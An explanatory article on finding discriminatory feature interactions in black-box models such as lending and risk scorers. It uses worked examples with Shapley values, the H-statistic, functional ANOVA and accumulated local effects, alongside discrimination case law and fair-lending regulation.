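# Detecting discriminatory feature interactions in black-box models, and whether explanations support causal claims

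## Opaque models, interacting features and discrimination

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past records, that takes some facts about a case and returns a score. Banks use such models to decide on loans, courts to help make bail decisions, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and employers to draw up shortlists. The facts a model takes in, such as age, income, postcode and hours worked, are called its features. A model can disadvantage people because of a combination of features even when each feature looks harmless alone. Finding such combinations and working out what they prove draws on statistics, game theory, discrimination law and the theory of causation.

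Discrimination by a model is hard to detect largely because nobody can read the model's decision rule. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, attributes this opacity to the same complexity that makes the models accurate. Deep neural networks and large sets of decision trees pick up high-order patterns in big datasets, and the resulting calculation is often too complex for the people it affects, the firms that deploy it or the regulators who oversee it to understand. A black-box model is one whose outputs an analyst can obtain for chosen inputs, but whose inner workings are either kept secret by the owner or too complicated to follow.

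A post-hoc explanation is a description of a trained model's behaviour, computed after training. Many such explanations are attributions, which assign each feature, or group of features, a number for its contribution to a prediction. Others use a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, or identify a small change to the input that would reverse the decision. An explanation may cover a single prediction or the whole model. Many require only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs.

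### A lender with one bad combination

A hypothetical lender's model has two features. W is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and P is 1 for a part-time worker and 0 for a full-time one. The features are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2, so the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The output f(W, P) is an approval score, which can be read as the chance of getting the loan. It is 0.8 for everyone except women who work part-time, for whom it is 0.4.

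| | Full-time (P = 0) | Part-time (P = 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (W = 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Women (W = 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Part-time work costs a man nothing here and costs a woman 0.4. The difference between those two effects is the interaction contrast:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0.4 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.8 = −0.4

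A model with no interactions is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of one-feature terms. If full-time men scored 0.8, full-time women and part-time men each scored 0.6, and part-time women scored 0.4, then being a woman and working part-time would each lower the score by 0.2. Together they would lower it by 0.4, so the contrast would be zero.

Whether two features interact can depend on the scale used for the score. Suppose the scores were 0.8 for full-time men, 0.4 for full-time women, 0.4 for part-time men and 0.2 for part-time women. The contrast is then +0.2, but it is zero on a logarithmic scale, because being a woman halves the score regardless of hours and working part-time halves it regardless of sex. The lender's interaction remains under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order, because three of the lender's four scores are equal and the other is lower.

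The statistical parity gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions. For women against men it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. This average doesn't show that full-time women get the same score as full-time men, while part-time women face a gap of −0.4, twice the overall figure. If the model also gave full-time men 0.4, men and women would both average 0.6, and so would part-time and full-time workers. An auditor checking one feature at a time would then find no gap, although the contrast would have doubled to −0.8.

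If a model has only two features, anyone can print a table of its outputs and inspect it. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million feature subsets in all, so people use summaries instead.

### Partial dependence and Shapley values

Partial dependence is the model's average output when an analyst sets chosen features to given values and lets the rest vary as in the data. To calculate it for W = 1, the analyst changes every applicant's sex to "woman", leaves hours unchanged, runs the model and averages the results. This gives 0.6, against 0.8 for W = 0. The figures for P are the same. Two separate plots would therefore each show a drop of 0.2, but neither would show that the drop requires both features at once. Comparing joint with single partial dependence shows the interaction, and formal measures of interaction strength build on that comparison.

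Attributions for a single prediction usually start from a value function v(S), which is the expected output given only the features in the set S, minus the average output (0.7 here). For a part-time woman, v is 0 when nothing is known, 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 when only her sex is known, −0.1 when only her hours are known, and 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 when both are known.

The Shapley value combines these numbers into one number per feature. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide gains among cooperating players, and here the players are features. We compute it by adding the features one at a time, crediting each with the change in v when it enters, and averaging over all possible orders. Sex contributes −0.1 if it enters first and −0.2 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is −0.15. The same calculation gives −0.15 for hours, and the two values add up to −0.3, the difference between this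 applicant's score and the average. With n features, the ones that enter before a given feature are exactly those in a set S in a fraction |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! of the orders. This fraction is the weight in the formula that Popoola and Sheppard give for SHAP, an influential method that applies Shapley values to models.

Each −0.15 is the sum of −0.1 for the feature by itself and half of a joint part of −0.1, which appears only when both features are known. The joint part is smaller in magnitude than the contrast of −0.4 because v uses the average applicant as its baseline, while the contrast uses full-time men. Interaction indices report the joint part separately.

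The mixing affects the explanations for people the lender has not harmed. A full-time woman and a full-time man both score 0.8, but the woman's Shapley values are −0.05 for sex and +0.15 for hours, while the man's are +0.05 and +0.05. The −0.05 is not a penalty on this woman, since changing "woman" to "man" in her application would leave her score unchanged. It comes from the ordering in which sex is added before hours, when she might still be a part-timer. Popoola and Sheppard use a similar invented pair, two applicants with equal outcomes and unequal explanations, to illustrate what they call procedural bias, meaning different reasoning for different groups. That diagnosis correctly describes the lender's model, in which hours matter only for women, but it does not show that this particular woman lost anything.

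In the example, W and P are independent, so learning that an applicant is a woman and overwriting the column with "woman" give the same average. Real data will not have this independence. When features are correlated, the two averages can differ, and whoever defines the value function has to choose between them.

### Direct, indirect and intersectional discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, express the two classic kinds of discrimination as violations of equalities between probabilities. Here y is the decision, z is the protected attribute and x is the other relevant features. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, is absent if P(y | x, z) = P(y | x, z′), meaning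 that the protected attribute makes no difference between people with the same x. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is absent if P(y | z) = P(y | z′), meaning that the groups fare equally overall, or if a business necessity justifies the difference. The standard example of indirect discrimination is redlining, in which banks refused loans based on neighbourhood and, in effect, on race.

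The hypothetical lender violates both equalities. If it did not use sex but marked down all part-time workers, and most part-time workers were women, it would violate only the equality for indirect discrimination.

That distinction now matters more in American lending than it did a year ago. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, had contained an "effects test" for indirect discrimination since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the test's removal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The Bureau reads the Act's phrase "on the basis of" as not referring to an action's effects, and it accepts that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged, as KPMG (2026) notes. The rule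 may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in court on October 29, according to their lawyers' announcement (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The rule change would not help a lender that openly used applicants' sex, since the ban on direct discrimination remains.

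Intersectional discrimination disadvantages people who have several protected attributes in a way that is not the sum of the disadvantages attached to each one. The lender as described is not an example, because part-time work is not a protected attribute. It would be one if P stood for being Black and the numbers stayed the same.

The case behind the concept is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which a federal district court in Missouri decided in 1976. Five Black women had sued over a "last hired, first fired" layoff policy at the company's St. Louis plant. The figures come from the Eighth Circuit's 1977 appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*. Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. None of the women it had employed to make seats and upholstery were Black. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 employees, in a metropolitan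 area where Black women were nearly 22% of the population. In January 1974 the company laid off all of them except the janitor.

The district court held that the women could allege race discrimination, sex discrimination or "either, but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had been hiring women for years, and it recommended combining the race claim with another lawsuit. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning. It upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent the rest back to the district court.

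In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) argues that the ruling showed how courts had come to define sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men. Under these definitions, Black women are protected only where their experience matches that of one of these groups. She acknowledges that some courts had decided differently, including a federal appeals court in 1980. But she found no case in which a court rejected a white man's claim of reverse discrimination for combining race and sex, though such claims usually do combine them.

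Crenshaw writes that Black women sometimes face the discrimination that white women face and sometimes the kind that Black men face. Often they experience the combined effects of both, and sometimes they experience discrimination as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". If race replaced hours in the lender's table, purely additive effects would give a contrast of zero, while discrimination against Black women as Black women would give a nonzero contrast. This translation is rough because she writes about legal doctrine and lived experience, and neither has a numerical scale for adding effects.

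She also describes a practical obstacle that any statistical search for such effects faces. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a woman alleging discrimination in promotion could use figures only for Black women, who held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts. The court noted that promoting just two Black women would have brought their number to the expected level, and it was unwilling to find disparate impact. Groups defined by more attributes contain fewer people, which makes it harder to tell a pattern from chance.

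### Why an interaction does not settle the matter

Unlawful discrimination does not require an interaction. A model that gave every man 0.8 and every woman 0.6 would be additive and openly discriminatory. Indirect discrimination can be additive too. In an example from Grabowicz and colleagues, biased clerks set interest rates at β₀ − x₁ − z, where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ the applicant's salary and z a code for race. A model trained on those decisions with race removed redlines applicants using another additive formula, β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂, where x₂ encodes the postcode and r is its correlation with race.

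An interaction does not by itself show discrimination either. Debt may matter more at low incomes than at high ones, and a model that reflects this does not obviously discriminate against anyone, unless the combination is a proxy (a stand-in for a protected attribute). Even when sex is one of the interacting features, a court may still want to hear the employer's reasons. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), a company refused applications from women with pre-school children but employed men with such children. Women made up 70–75% of the applicants and 75–80% of those hired, so comparing all women with all men revealed no problem. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an employer may not have one hiring policy for mothers of young children and another for fathers. But it added that if family obligations were demonstrably more relevant to job performance for a woman than for a man, that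 could arguably count as a genuine occupational qualification, and it sent the case back for evidence. Justice Marshall agreed with the outcome but thought this exception much too broad. He would have limited it to jobs that need physical characteristics found in only one sex, such as some acting roles.

The facts in *Phillips* match those of the invented lender in almost every cell, but they did not settle the question of justification. A parity gap does not settle it either. Grabowicz and colleagues cite a disparity in graduate admissions at Berkeley that was accepted as legal. Women had a lower admission rate than men because they applied to departments that admitted fewer people.

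### The model and the world

It helps to separate three questions: what the model does, whether that is discriminatory, and what is true of the world the data came from. For the lender's model, the table of four scores answers the first question, and anyone who can submit applications can fill it in. Whether the 0.4 is discriminatory depends on law, reasons and what counts as a relevant difference. The table cannot show whether part-time women really repay less often or, if they do, why. The model may have learned from the decisions of clerks who disliked lending to them, or from repayment records, which may be accurate or badly kept.

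Grabowicz and colleagues point out that a model is causal with respect to its own predictions, whether or not it represents causal relations in the world. If we overwrite an input, any change in the output is an effect of that input. The data-generating process is the real mechanism that produced the data, including how people made the records. It is separate from the model, and reasoning about it requires its own terms.

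A structural causal model is a set of equations that each define one variable in terms of its direct causes and random noise. It usually comes with a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with that value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Observing that a variable has some value is different, because the observation is also evidence about the variable's causes.

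Suppose half of all applicants look after a relative. Among these carers, 80% work part-time, compared with 20% of everyone else. Carers have a 30% chance of missing a payment and others have a 10% chance, and working hours have no effect on payments. The rate of missed payments is then 26% among part-timers and 14% among full-timers. But if every applicant were moved to part-time work, or every applicant to full-time work, the rate would be 20% either way. Caring is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated without either affecting the other. A model that included working hours but not caring would predict missed payments better by using the 12-point difference, and its user could easily conclude that part-time work causes them.

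A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed makes them appear related. If a bank lends to anyone with a high income or a wealthy guarantor, and the two are unrelated in the population, they will still look like substitutes among its borrowers, because a borrower without a high income must have a guarantor. Repayment records exist only for people who got loans, so a model trained on them uses data from a group selected this way. A feature can also be a collider. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that if both the outcome and the protected attribute affect a feature, training on it can give the protected attribute an influence in the model that it does not have in the world.

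## Measuring interactions across a whole model

Statisticians measured interactions long before black-box models existed. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces the subject back to the 1840s, when John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran farming experiments at Rothamsted in England that covered every combination of treatments. R. A. Fisher's analysis of variance (ANOVA) followed in the 1920s. An analyst who can query a model can run the same kind of experiment on it.

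In the usual formal definition, a group of features interacts if the model does not equal any sum of functions that each leave out at least one of them. If three features interact, every pair among them does too.

### Splitting a model into terms

Functional ANOVA rewrites a model f as a sum of terms, one for each group of features:

f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … 

Here g₀ is the model's average output, each gⱼ is a one-feature term and each gⱼₖ is a pair term. The sum continues up to a term for all the features together, which absorbs whatever is left, so the split is always exact. If the features are independent, a one-feature term is simply the partial dependence curve minus the average. A pair term is the joint partial dependence of two features, minus the average and the two one-feature terms. For the hypothetical lender, who marks down only part-time women, this gives:

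| | Average | Sex term | Hours term | Pair term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time man | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Part-time man | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.8 |
| Full-time woman | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.8 |
| Part-time woman | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Independence also makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Each term's share of that variance is its Sobol index. In the lender's model, sex, hours and the pair each contribute 0.01 to the scores' variance of 0.03, so each has an index of 1/3.

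The pair term can be negative for a group that loses nothing. It is −0.1 for full-time men because the two one-feature terms alone would give them 0.9, and their actual score is 0.8. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that for two yes-or-no features, an AND rule and an OR rule have the same interaction pattern with opposite signs. A lender that gave 0.8 to full-time men and 0.4 to everyone else would therefore have the same three Sobol indices as the lender in the table. The indices measure how much of the variation comes from the combination, so the auditor still has to look at the scores to see who loses.

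### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, proposed what is probably the best-known measure of interaction strength. For features j and k it is

H² = Σ [Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) − Fⱼ(xⱼ) − Fₖ(xₖ)]² / Σ Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)²

where each F is a partial dependence function, shifted to average zero, and the sums run over the records in the data. The numerator is the part of the joint effect that the two separate curves miss. For the lender, the centred joint partial dependence is +0.1 in three cells and −0.3 in the fourth, and each one-feature curve is ±0.1. The remainder is ±0.1 in every cell, so H² = 0.04/0.12 = 1/3.

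If the model instead gives a score of 0.8 when W = P and 0.6 otherwise, full-time women and part-time men score 0.2 lower than everyone else. But men, women, full-timers and part-timers all average 0.7, so both one-feature curves are flat and H² = 1.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect with a random forest. In its simulated data, one feature has a slope of −6 or +6 depending on the sign of another, and the average curve for the first feature is almost flat. The paper recommends also plotting one curve per case, known as an individual conditional expectation curve. In the original lender's model, these curves stay level for men as hours change and drop by 0.4 for women. The plot shows that something interacts with hours, but the analyst still has to work out what.

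Friedman and Popescu also define versions of H for one feature against all the others and for three features at once. They suggest starting with single features, then testing pairs among those that interact with any other feature, then triples. They tested this on 5,000 artificial records with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome. Three of the eight interacted as a triple, two interacted as a pair, and three had additive effects. After subtracting the values expected by chance, they recovered the triple and the pair, and found no sign of interactions among the additive features. The artificial features were unrelated to each other, which makes interactions easier to detect.

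On real data, H can be high even when an interaction barely changes the prediction. If the score were 0.701 when W = P and 0.699 otherwise, H² would still be 1, although nobody loses more than 0.002. Friedman and Popescu acknowledge that an interaction can be statistically clear but have little influence. The documentation of *hstats*, an R package that computes these statistics, suggests reporting the square root of the average squared remainder, which is in the units of the prediction. That figure is 0.1 for both the original lender and the 0.8/0.6 version, and 0.001 for the 0.701/0.699 version. It seems clearly better than H² for ranking pairs by how much they could hurt someone.

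The number of predictions needed to compute H for all pairs grows with the square of the number of records and the square of the number of features. The package therefore samples 500 records by default, and according to its documentation, the estimates are typically not very robust.

### Imitating the model with pair terms

An auditor can also fit a readable surrogate model to the black box's outputs and inspect the surrogate. A common choice is a GA2M, a generalised additive model with selected pair terms. Its prediction is the sum of one-feature curves and a limited number of two-feature tables, all of which the auditor can plot. The fitting procedure first fits the one-feature curves as well as possible, then fits pair terms to the residuals. The user chooses how many pairs to allow. Microsoft's InterpretML software includes a version called the explainable boosting machine.

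An imitation can only contain the kinds of terms that its designer allowed. Suppose a model takes 0.4 off the score of people who have all of three particular traits, and the traits are independent and each present in half of the population. The best imitation limited to one-feature and pair terms reproduces 6/7 of the variance, which looks like a good fit. But it takes only 0.35 off people with all three traits, and it takes 0.05 off people with exactly two, whom the real model does not penalise. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) found that one-feature and pair terms often captured most of the variance of the models it examined. This is encouraging for summarising typical behaviour but less so for detecting discrimination, because a small group contributes little variance even if the model penalises it heavily.

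The same model can also be split into single-feature and pair terms in more than one way, a problem Lengerich and colleagues set out to fix. The lender's model can be written as 0.8 − 0.4·W·P, which has a pair term and no separate penalty for women, or as the sum in the table above, which has a sex term of −0.1 for women. Both versions give identical scores, so the scores alone can't be used to tell whether the model penalises women as such. Functional ANOVA selects one version by assigning as little variance as possible to the interaction.

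Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm, which they call purification, gets there by moving averages out of the pair table. For the lender, the table starts with −0.4 for part-time women and zeros elsewhere:

- The women's row averages −0.2. Moving that into the sex term leaves +0.2 for full-time women and −0.2 for part-time women.
- The columns now average +0.1 for full-timers and −0.1 for part-timers. Moving those into the hours term leaves ±0.1 in every cell.
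- The sex term is now 0 for men and −0.2 for women. Moving its average into the constant lowers the constant from 0.8 to 0.7 and gives the terms in the table.

Before purification, the latitude and longitude table in a model of Californian house prices showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco caused this artefact, and purification removed it.

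The averages in these steps depend on how common each kind of applicant is. Suppose the lender keeps the same rule but only 10% of applicants work part-time, still independently of sex. The average gap between men and women shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. The Sobol index for sex falls from 33% to 5%, those for hours and for the pair rise to 47% each, and H² rises from 0.33 to 0.47. A part-time woman still gets 0.4. A difference in interaction strength between two banks, or between two years at one bank, can therefore come entirely from who applied.

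Lengerich and colleagues saw this dependence in an imitation of COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and guides bail decisions. They used data the news organisation ProPublica published on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Before purification, many one-feature effects in a boosted-tree model had the opposite sign from those in other additive models. Purification made the models much more consistent, but the strength of the effects still varied considerably with the population the researchers assumed. They conclude that an audit should use the true distribution of the data, but acknowledge that auditors seldom know it.

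### Correlated features and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence overwrites some features and keeps the rest unchanged. If age and years of work experience are both features, this produces 20-year-olds with 30 years of experience. The training data contain no such people, so the model's output for them is more or less arbitrary, but it counts as much as any other output in the average. H is computed from partial dependence, so it has the same problem. According to the *hstats* documentation, it can even exceed 1, although it should be a proportion.

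*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) fits a large decision tree to 200 records with two almost equal features, x₁ and x₂, and an outcome of x₁ + x₂². The partial dependence curves are badly wrong because they use the tree's predictions in regions with no data. Averaging only over records that have a given value of x₁ avoids those regions, but it mixes the effect of x₁ with that of x₂ because the two rise together.

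His alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), measures how the output responds to small changes in a feature. The analyst divides the feature's range into short intervals. For each record in an interval, the analyst moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge, keeps the other features fixed, and notes the change in output. Averaging these changes within each interval and adding the averages from left to right gives the curve. The inputs stay realistic because each record moves only a short way, and the effects of the other features cancel out because each record is compared with itself. For a pair of features, the analyst uses small rectangles instead of intervals, averages the interaction contrast over their four corners, accumulates the results, and subtracts the one-feature effects from the total.

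In Apley's example the ALE curves were close to the true effects, as they were in all 50 repetitions with a neural network, for which partial dependence was often useless. ALE also needs fewer predictions. With 50 grid values per feature, partial dependence needs 25 times as many as ALE for a single feature and 625 times as many for a pair.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) directly compares how well partial dependence and ALE find interactions. Its method, GADGET, splits the data into regions so that a feature's effect varies as little as possible within each region. In a simulation with one true interaction, GADGET made nearly the same splits with partial dependence as with ALE up to a correlation of 0.7. At 0.9, with a neural network, the partial dependence version made its first split on the wrong feature in 30%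 of the runs, while the ALE version never did.

ALE relies on small changes in a feature's value, which many protected attributes don't allow. Changing "man" to "woman" covers the entire range in one step, so the resulting input may be as unrealistic as any in partial dependence. ALE and partial dependence can also disagree about the effect of a single feature when correlated features interact. For the model x₁·x₂ with standard normal features and correlation ρ, partial dependence gives no separate effect of x₁, while ALE gives ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. Apley considers this debate largely academic, since nobody should interpret one-feature effects alone when the interaction is that strong.

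Molnar and colleagues describe a general trade-off between methods that vary a feature independently of the others, which reveal the model's mechanism, and methods that respect the correlations between features, which reveal associations in the data. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that importance measures of the two types often give drastically different results. A discrimination audit that asks whether an applicant would be treated differently if they were of another sex needs to vary sex alone. But this can produce applicants who cannot exist, and the model's behaviour towards them should not count as evidence because it harms nobody.

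*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) extends these tools by using the small steps of ALE to recover the shape of an interaction as well as its presence. In the function x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5·x₁·x₂, the slope with respect to x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. At a fixed value of x₁, only 0.5x₂ varies between records, so it must come from the interaction. SAILS fits an additive model to such slopes and classifies each interaction as linear, as a product of two one-feature functions, or as neither. It worked well for pairs of features in simulations, but had limitations when features were strongly correlated and for interactions of more than two features.

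Ferrere and colleagues instead work on functional ANOVA. When features are correlated, calculating its terms from partial dependence no longer isolates pure interactions. Statisticians have long had another definition for this case, which requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its own features. Ferrere and colleagues give the first explicit formula for these terms when the features are continuous, which turns the calculation into a regression. Their proof assumes that the probability density never gets arbitrarily close to zero within the features' range, so it does not cover the worst cases, where some combinations, like the experienced 20-year-old, are impossible. Terms for different features can also remain correlated, and then the variance does not divide into a separate share for each term.

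### Interactions that correlation creates

If two features are nearly equal, so are x₁² and x₁·x₂. A model can therefore fit a curve in one feature by using a product of the two, and Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions of this kind. A curve in one feature can also stand in for a product. In simulations in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026), this is why a purely additive method did well at detecting two features that acted only through their product, at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9.

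Such an interaction does not exist in the world, but the model does contain it. It has little effect on the scores of people whose two features have similar values. For the few people whose values differ, x₁² and x₁·x₂ can be far apart, so their scores can depend on which term the model happened to learn.

To judge whether a measured interaction is an artefact, an analyst needs to know what H values would appear without interactions. Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model to the data and add its shuffled errors back to its predictions to create artificial outcomes. They then retrain the full model on these outcomes and recompute H. Repeating this gives a range of H values for data with the same correlations but no interactions.

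Herbinger and colleagues' procedure, PINT, is simpler. It repeatedly shuffles the real outcomes among the records, retrains the model, and measures how much each feature's effect varies between records. Shuffling keeps the correlations between features but removes every link between the features and the outcome. A feature counts as interacting if its effect varies more in the original model than in 95% of the retrained ones. In one simulation, x₁ and x₂ interacted, x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂, and x₄ was irrelevant. H was above zero for all four features, and an analyst might have accepted x₃ as interacting, depending on the threshold. PINT rejected x₃ and x₄ every time and almost always kept x₁ and x₂.

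Herbinger and colleagues stress that PINT is not a formal statistical test, since shuffling creates only one of the many ways the data could lack interactions. Its false-positive rate can exceed the nominal 5% if some features closely track others and a model learns the false pattern more readily than the real one. Both procedures also require retraining, so an auditor who can only query a bank's model, without its training data or code, would have to test a substitute.

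Herbinger and colleagues also applied PINT and GADGET to a model they trained to predict the COMPAS risk category of 3,373 defendants from age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. On average, the predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants, and for women than for men. PINT flagged all five features as interacting. GADGET then divided the defendants by age and prior crimes, which removed 86% of the variation in effects and revealed a pattern that the average curves had hidden. The differences by ethnicity and gender were small for older defendants with few prior crimes and for younger ones with many, but larger for people over 32 with many prior crimes and for younger people with few. The researchers note that the finding applies to their model and not to the commercial system.

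### Additive networks with interactions of any order

Some researchers build the terms into the model instead of decomposing it after training. A neural additive model is a sum of small neural networks that each take one feature. An any-order version also includes networks that take two or more features, so anyone can see which groups of features interact.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) examines how such interactions make decisions harder to explain. An explanation here is the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision however the other features vary within a chosen range. If the lender approves scores of 0.5 and above, a full-time woman's hours alone guarantee her approval. Guaranteeing a part-time woman's refusal takes both sex and hours, so her explanation includes the harmful combination. Without interactions, each feature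 has its own worst-case effect on the score, and an analyst can leave out the least influential features one by one until the decision could change. With interactions, the effect of leaving out one feature depends on which others have already been left out. Refaeli and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, finding the smallest set then takes exponentially many checks in the worst case, even if no interaction involves more than some fixed number of features.

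They found two ways around this. One is to require a stricter guarantee, which lets the algorithm examine each term separately. The other keeps the original guarantee but applies only when the interactions fall into small groups that share no features. On the German Credit dataset, the second method's explanations used 31% of the features on average, against 55% and 66% for two methods that remove features one at a time. On a bike-rental dataset, raising the maximum order from 2 to 4 increased accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930. The algorithm solved every case up to order 3, but order 4 was substantially harder. These guarantees apply to the additive network itself, so if an auditor trains one to imitate a bank's hidden model, the guarantees do not cover the bank's decisions.

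## Measuring interactions in a single prediction

The measures in the previous section average over a population. To explain an individual score, such as that of a woman who has been refused a loan, most analysts use Shapley values, which give one number per feature.

### What one number per feature hides

The full-time woman's Shapley value of −0.05 for sex is the sum of −0.1 for her sex alone and half of an interaction of +0.1. Reporting the interaction separately shows that it offsets the −0.1, so her sex does not change the prediction once her hours are known. For a part-time woman, the interaction is −0.1 and adds to the penalty.

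Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that the Shapley value always shares out interactions in this way. If f_i, f_ij and f_ijk are the terms for one feature, a pair and a triple, then

φ_i = f_i + ½ Σ f_ij + ⅓ Σ f_ijk + …

Very different models can therefore produce the same explanation. Suppose another lender gives 1.0 to full-time men, 0.7 to full-time women and to part-time men, and 0.4 to part-time women. This model is additive and penalises women whatever their hours. A part-time woman gets −0.15 for sex and −0.15 for hours, the same values she gets from the lender that penalises only part-time women.

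A feature can also have a Shapley value of zero for someone whose score it lowers. Suppose the scores are 0.55 for full-time men, 0.75 for part-time men, 0.85 for full-time women and 0.65 for part-time women. A part-time woman's score would rise by 0.1 if the lender changed only her recorded sex. But women on average score 0.05 above the overall mean of 0.7, and half of her interaction term of −0.1 cancels that 0.05. Her Shapley value for sex is therefore zero, and an auditor who looked only at decisions with a large attribution for sex would skip hers.

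*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares a feature's effect when the other features take random values with its effect in the actual case, then labels the feature as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated or reversed. Across eight datasets and six types of model, 45–57% of pairs of features with nearly identical Shapley-based attributions got different labels. By these rules, sex is "amplified" for the lender's part-time women (−0.1 alone, −0.2 in context) and "gated" for full-time women (−0.1 alone, 0 in context), because working full-time removes the penalty.

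Different decision rules can also produce the same interaction value. Suppose half of applicants have a high income and, independently, half have a guarantor. One bank approves anyone with either, and another requires both. At the first bank, an applicant with both has an interaction of −0.25, because either one would have been enough. At the second, an applicant with a high income but no guarantor also has −0.25, because the income is useless without a guarantor. In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished these two situations, while the labels were right about three quarters of the time. Applying the same labels to Shapley interaction values worked about as well, provided the analyst also used the attribution of the remaining features, so that attribution seems to matter more than the new estimation method.

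Interactions can also be asymmetric, where one feature removes another's influence but keeps its own. Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions*, compute each feature's influence when another is already present. In the film review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", the word "surprisingly" had a large Shapley value towards a positive rating but no influence once "worst" was present, while "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present. The full-time woman in the lender example is similar, since knowing her hours makes her sex irrelevant but not the reverse.

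### Four interaction indices

With more than two features, the joint effect of features i and j can depend on which other features T are already known:

δ_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

Interaction indices average this quantity over all possible sets T. They differ in how they weight the sets and in how they treat interactions among more features than the order of the explanation, which is the size of the largest group they report. Below, n is the total number of features, t is the number of features in T, and the order is two.

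| Index | Weight on δ_ij(T) | Number for a single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | t!(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! | Shapley value |
| n-Shapley values | t!(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! | Shapley value minus half of the feature's pair interactions |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2·t!(n − t − 1)! / n! | v({i}) − v(∅) |
| Faith-Shap | 6·(t + 1)!(n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)! | fitted together with the pairs |

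The weights come from axioms, four of which define the ordinary Shapley value. Linearity requires that the explanation of a sum of two value functions be the sum of their explanations. Symmetry gives equal numbers to features that play equal roles, and the dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never interacts or contributes. Efficiency requires all the numbers to add up to the total, v(all features) − v(∅). Only the Shapley value satisfies all four for single features, but many indices satisfy them for groups (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022, *Faith-Shap*), so each proposal has to add a requirement.

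The game theorists Grabisch and Roubens introduced the general Shapley interaction index in 1999. It rests on a recursive axiom, which requires the interaction of i and j to equal i's Shapley value when j is always present minus i's Shapley value when j is absent. The index does not satisfy efficiency, because the Shapley values already add up to the total and the pair values are extra. For a group of s features, the weight becomes t!(n − t − s)!/(n − s + 1)!, and δ becomes the corresponding alternating sum over the group's subsets.

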